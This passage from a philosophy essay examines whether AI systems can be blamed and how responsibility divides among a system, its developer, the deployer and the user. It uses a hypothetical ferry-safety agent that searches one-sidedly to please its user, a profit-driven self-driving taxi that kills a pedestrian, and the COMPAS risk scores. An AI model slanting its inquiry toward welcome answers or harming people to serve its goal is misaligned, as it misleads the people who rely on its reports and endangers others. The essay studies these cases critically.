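The harbourmaster can adjust his thermometer, so being changeable can't be enough to make something blameworthy. A surveyor who hears that he missed the stern can see why that matters and look at the stern next time. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were somewhere between the thermometer and the surveyor, since they mostly answered criticism by adding caveats.

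### What change means without memory

A surveyor who makes a mistake on Monday is the same man who hears the complaint on Friday and does better the following week. But if an AI agent keeps no memory between tasks, the conversation in which it approved the ferries ends on Monday. If the manager complains in a new one on Friday, the model has the same weights but no record of the search. It may apologise, but it has to rely on the manager's account of what it did wrong.

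The complaint can still do some good in Friday's conversation, since the agent can take it as a reason to look for unfavourable evidence. That would be a real response to criticism, but it would end with the conversation. The company could make the improvement last by adding a standing instruction, or the developer could do so by retraining the model. In both cases someone other than the agent would make the change, as the harbourmaster does with his thermometer. If the agent had a memory file and wrote the lesson down itself, the change would be more like the surveyor's.

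An agent without memory can still be blameworthy, because lack of memory removes much of the point of *expressing* blame to the agent, but not the grounds for it. A surveyor who loses each day's memories overnight can still be careful or careless on Monday. If he is careless, forgetting it by Tuesday doesn't make Monday's inspection any better, though telling him off on Tuesday would be nearly pointless and rather unkind.

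Blame normally directs distrust and criticism at the same target, but here the targets differ. The company should distrust the model, because whatever made it search badly on Monday is still in its weights. But only a conversation can consider a criticism and respond to it, and the conversation that deserved the criticism is over.

On Piovarchy's account, this may matter less than it seems. He claims that the *practice* of blame makes people better inquirers, not that every instance does. If the developer collects users' complaints and trains the next model on them, the practice could have the same effect on models, gradually disposing them to follow the evidence. But it might only dispose them to avoid complaints, especially if users complain about unwelcome answers as often as false ones. The mechanism also assumes that the target dislikes being blamed. That is doubtful for the model but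 not for the developer, which stands to lose customers.

### The case of the ruthless taxi

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, argue that some AI systems can be blameworthy in the attributability sense, in which conduct reflects badly on whoever is responsible for it. They begin with Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. Stopping would cost him time and nobody is watching, so he runs the man over. Tesber is a self-driving taxi that has learned to maximise profit and does the same thing for the same reason. They argue that if Travis is blameworthy for his indifference, so is Tesber:

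1. An agent is blameworthy for its conduct if its lack of an intrinsic desire for something right or good explains that conduct. (An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake.)
2. Systems like Tesber can have intrinsic desires, and Tesber's only one on the road is for profit.
3. So Tesber has no intrinsic desire to avoid killing people.
4. This lack explains why it ran the man over.
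5. So Tesber is blameworthy for running him over.

The first step comes from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder. To support the second step, Altehenger and colleagues go through the main theories of desire. Some theories define a desire by the behaviour it produces, or by its function, and Tesber plausibly meets their conditions. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory defines it by learning. If a man's brain is set up so that seeing people smile at him tends to strengthen his tendency to repeat whatever he has just done, he intrinsically wants people to smile at him. Many AI systems learn from rewards in a similar way. Only a theory that ties desire to feelings would threaten the second step, and even then, whether AI systems could have those feelings would remain an open question.

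The fourth step needs care because countless absences make no difference worth mentioning. A crop may fail because the rains didn't come, but not because aliens didn't arrive to give everything eternal life. Altehenger and colleagues require that the missing thing could easily have been present and would then have made a difference. Tesber's engineers could easily have given it a desire not to kill people, and it would then have stopped. A toddler or a dog couldn't easily have had such a sophisticated desire, so the argument doesn't make them blameworthy.

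This blame is mild. It means disapproving of what Tesber did and judging Tesber ruthless, without resenting Tesber or suggesting that it deserves punishment. Altehenger and colleagues add that it doesn't matter who made Tesber ruthless, since a ruthless man is ruthless whatever his upbringing.

Their treatment of the fourth step makes a system's own fault depend heavily on how flexible its makers' design was, which is strange. Tesber differs from the dog because its engineers could easily have made it better, and that seems at least as good a reason to blame the engineers. If they had built the taxi on a design so rigid that it could never have acquired a concern for human life, Tesber would apparently have the dog's excuse, even if it ran the man over for exactly the same reason.

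### Whether it makes sense to blame AI systems

In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) ask whether there is reason to extend our *practice* of blame to AI systems. They treat this as separate from whether a system is blameworthy, because they think it could make sense to blame a system that isn't blameworthy, or make no sense to blame one that is. They consider only systems that meet three conditions proposed by Christian List: the system has states that represent how things are, has states that motivate it, and can act on both.

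They argue that blame has several valuable effects, and that if enough of these remain when the target is an AI system, we have some reason to blame such systems, though other reasons might outweigh it. They don't count retribution among these effects, because they doubt that harming the guilty is good in itself and don't see how blame could harm a system that has no painful experiences. But people can also use blame to protest, to show commitment to a norm, and to start a conversation about what happened, which third parties can join even if the target can't.

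These benefits don't make the target blameworthy. Altehenger and colleagues compare blaming something that isn't blameworthy to being amused by a joke that isn't funny. Laughing might be useful, but it wouldn't make the joke any funnier. One can therefore accept the argument about the practice and still think the ferry agent deserves no blame.

### From harmful conduct to bad belief

Neither argument is about belief. The argument about Tesber concerns behaviour that makes sense given what an agent wants and doesn't want, and running the man over makes sense for a taxi that wants only profit. Beliefs don't usually make sense in that way, since wanting the ferries to be sound is no reason to think they are.

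However, searching, ignoring a result and stopping early are all conduct. Suppose the ferry agent wanted only to finish quickly and please its user, and had no intrinsic desire for an accurate answer. Suppose also that its developer could easily have given it that desire, and that it would then have looked for reports of cracks. An argument like the one about Tesber would then apply to its search. Blame for the resulting belief would be derivative, as it is on Peels's account, and would face the same objection that such blame is not really blame for the belief.

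But a badly worded query can also produce a one-sided search, even when the agent cares about the truth. To blame an agent for a lack of concern, we would need evidence that more concern would have changed what it did. If the same model searched both sides thoroughly whenever its instructions emphasised accuracy, that would be some evidence. If it still searched badly, it would seem to lack skill rather than concern, and the argument would not apply.

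On Luvisotto's account, a belief can reflect badly on its holder directly, which suggests another way to extend the argument. But this departs from Altehenger and colleagues, who rely on desires to avoid assuming that AI systems make judgements about what matters.

The argument about the practice of blame applies to belief more easily. If the company publicly condemns the agent's search, it protests, makes clear that it won't accept one-sided safety reports, and gives other ferry operators a reason to check their own. But it could do most of this by criticising the report or the developer instead. Criticising the agent by name is most useful when others use the same model, because they then know what to distrust.

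### Dividing responsibility between the system and people

Two cases show how the division can vary. In the first, COMPAS scored Brisha Borden an 8 and Vernon Prater, who had a more serious record, a 3. According to Ma and Valton, it drew on information such as a defendant's family history of imprisonment, acquaintances who took drugs, and fights at school. In the second, the ferry case, suppose the company bought and set up the agent, and one of its managers asked the question and acted on the answer.

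| | COMPAS | Ferry agent |
|---|---|---|
| **System** | Turned the information it received into a score | Chose its searches, weighed what it found and decided when to stop |
| **Developer** | Decided which information counted and how, and could compare scores across groups | Shaped the model's habits, and could test whether users' hopes affected its searches |
| **Deployer** | The court authority decided whether to use the scores and what to tell judges about them | The company wrote the standing instructions, set the budget and decided who had to approve a report |
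| **User** | The judge decided how much the score should count | The manager worded the question and could read the list of searches before acting |

COMPAS didn't govern any inquiry, since it couldn't look for a missing fact, doubt its information or decide that it had too little. It also fails List's conditions, because nothing in it functions as a goal that it acts to achieve. One can call its scores biased, and perhaps say that they wronged Borden, but blaming COMPAS makes little more sense than blaming the thermometer, and if anyone is to blame, it is the people involved.

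Ma and Valton imagine a judge who adopts the score as her own opinion of Borden and gives Borden a longer sentence because of it. The judge would be responsible for that opinion, and a score of 8 for a few juvenile misdemeanours might have made her question it. But she might never see Prater's file, and the disparity is obvious only to someone who can compare cases. The developer and the court authority could compare them, so they had a better opportunity than any single judge to discover that the scores were unfair.

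The ferry case is similar in this respect. The manager was best placed to catch this particular error, because he could have read the searches and seen that nearly all of them were for good news. The developer could best discover the underlying tendency by putting the same question to the model thousands of times, with and without a hopeful remark from the user. But here the agent made choices of its own between the question and the report. If it was able to recognise that its search was slanted, some of the fault arguably lay in how it inquired.

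How much the people are to blame depends on what they knew and did. If the developer's tests showed that the model searched for whatever users hoped to hear, and the developer sold it for safety work without a warning, the developer is seriously at fault. If the developer gave a warning and the company ignored it to save money, more of the blame belongs to the company. If the manager read the searches, saw the problem and sent the ferries out anyway, he is much like Clifford's shipowner.

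The agent may also go wrong even though everyone took reasonable care. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*, because a serious harm has occurred and nobody seems to be responsible for it. Altehenger and colleagues think their account might help close such gaps if all we want is *something* that was responsible in an important sense. It wouldn't help the passengers get compensation. Altehenger and Menges describe List's proposal that an AI system should be backed by assets or insurance so that someone can pay for the harm it does. That seems sensible, and it doesn't depend on whether the system is blameworthy.

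### When blaming the system excuses people

Blaming one party for an error doesn't reduce the blame that others deserve. If a shipowner hires a surveyor he knows to be careless, and the surveyor misses a rotten plank, the surveyor's carelessness doesn't make the owner any less reckless. Altehenger and colleagues likewise say that blaming Tesber is compatible with blaming its designers and users. Each person's fault depends on what that person did or failed to do, whether or not the system was also at fault.

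A system's independence can sometimes give people a valid excuse. If an agent had done well in thorough, varied tests and then failed in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen, its developer would have a good defence. That defence would be that the developer had taken care, not that the agent was to blame, so a developer that had tested nothing could not use it, however independently the agent had acted.

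In practice, though, people may be tempted to treat blame as if blaming one party left less for the others. Suppose the developer, the company and the manager each have a check that would catch nine out of ten bad reports, and the checks fail independently. If all three carry out their checks, one bad report in a thousand gets through. If the manager skips his because the others are checking, ten in a thousand get through, and if everyone reasons as he does, all of them do. Afterwards, each can truthfully say that either of the others could have prevented the accident. If the agent supposedly "decided" for itself, all three can blame it too.

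An AI system is a particularly convenient target for blame. It can't lose its job or pay damages, and if it keeps no memory, it can't even dispute what people say about it. When customers stop trusting it, the developer loses business, but only if they connect the two. The developer could avoid even that by renaming the model and selling the same weights.

Companies can also push blame onto users. A notice that managers must verify every result would be fair if they could see the agent's searches and had an hour to read them. If the company bought the agent so one manager could approve forty reports a day, the notice would mainly protect the company.

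The ferry company might tell the passengers' families that "the AI made a mistake". That would be true, and it might even be fair to the agent. But the families could still ask who chose the agent, who knew how it searched, who signed the report, and what the company has changed since. If the same agent still has the same instructions, and the same manager still approves its reports without reading the searches, then blaming the agent has mainly excused the people who could prevent the next error.
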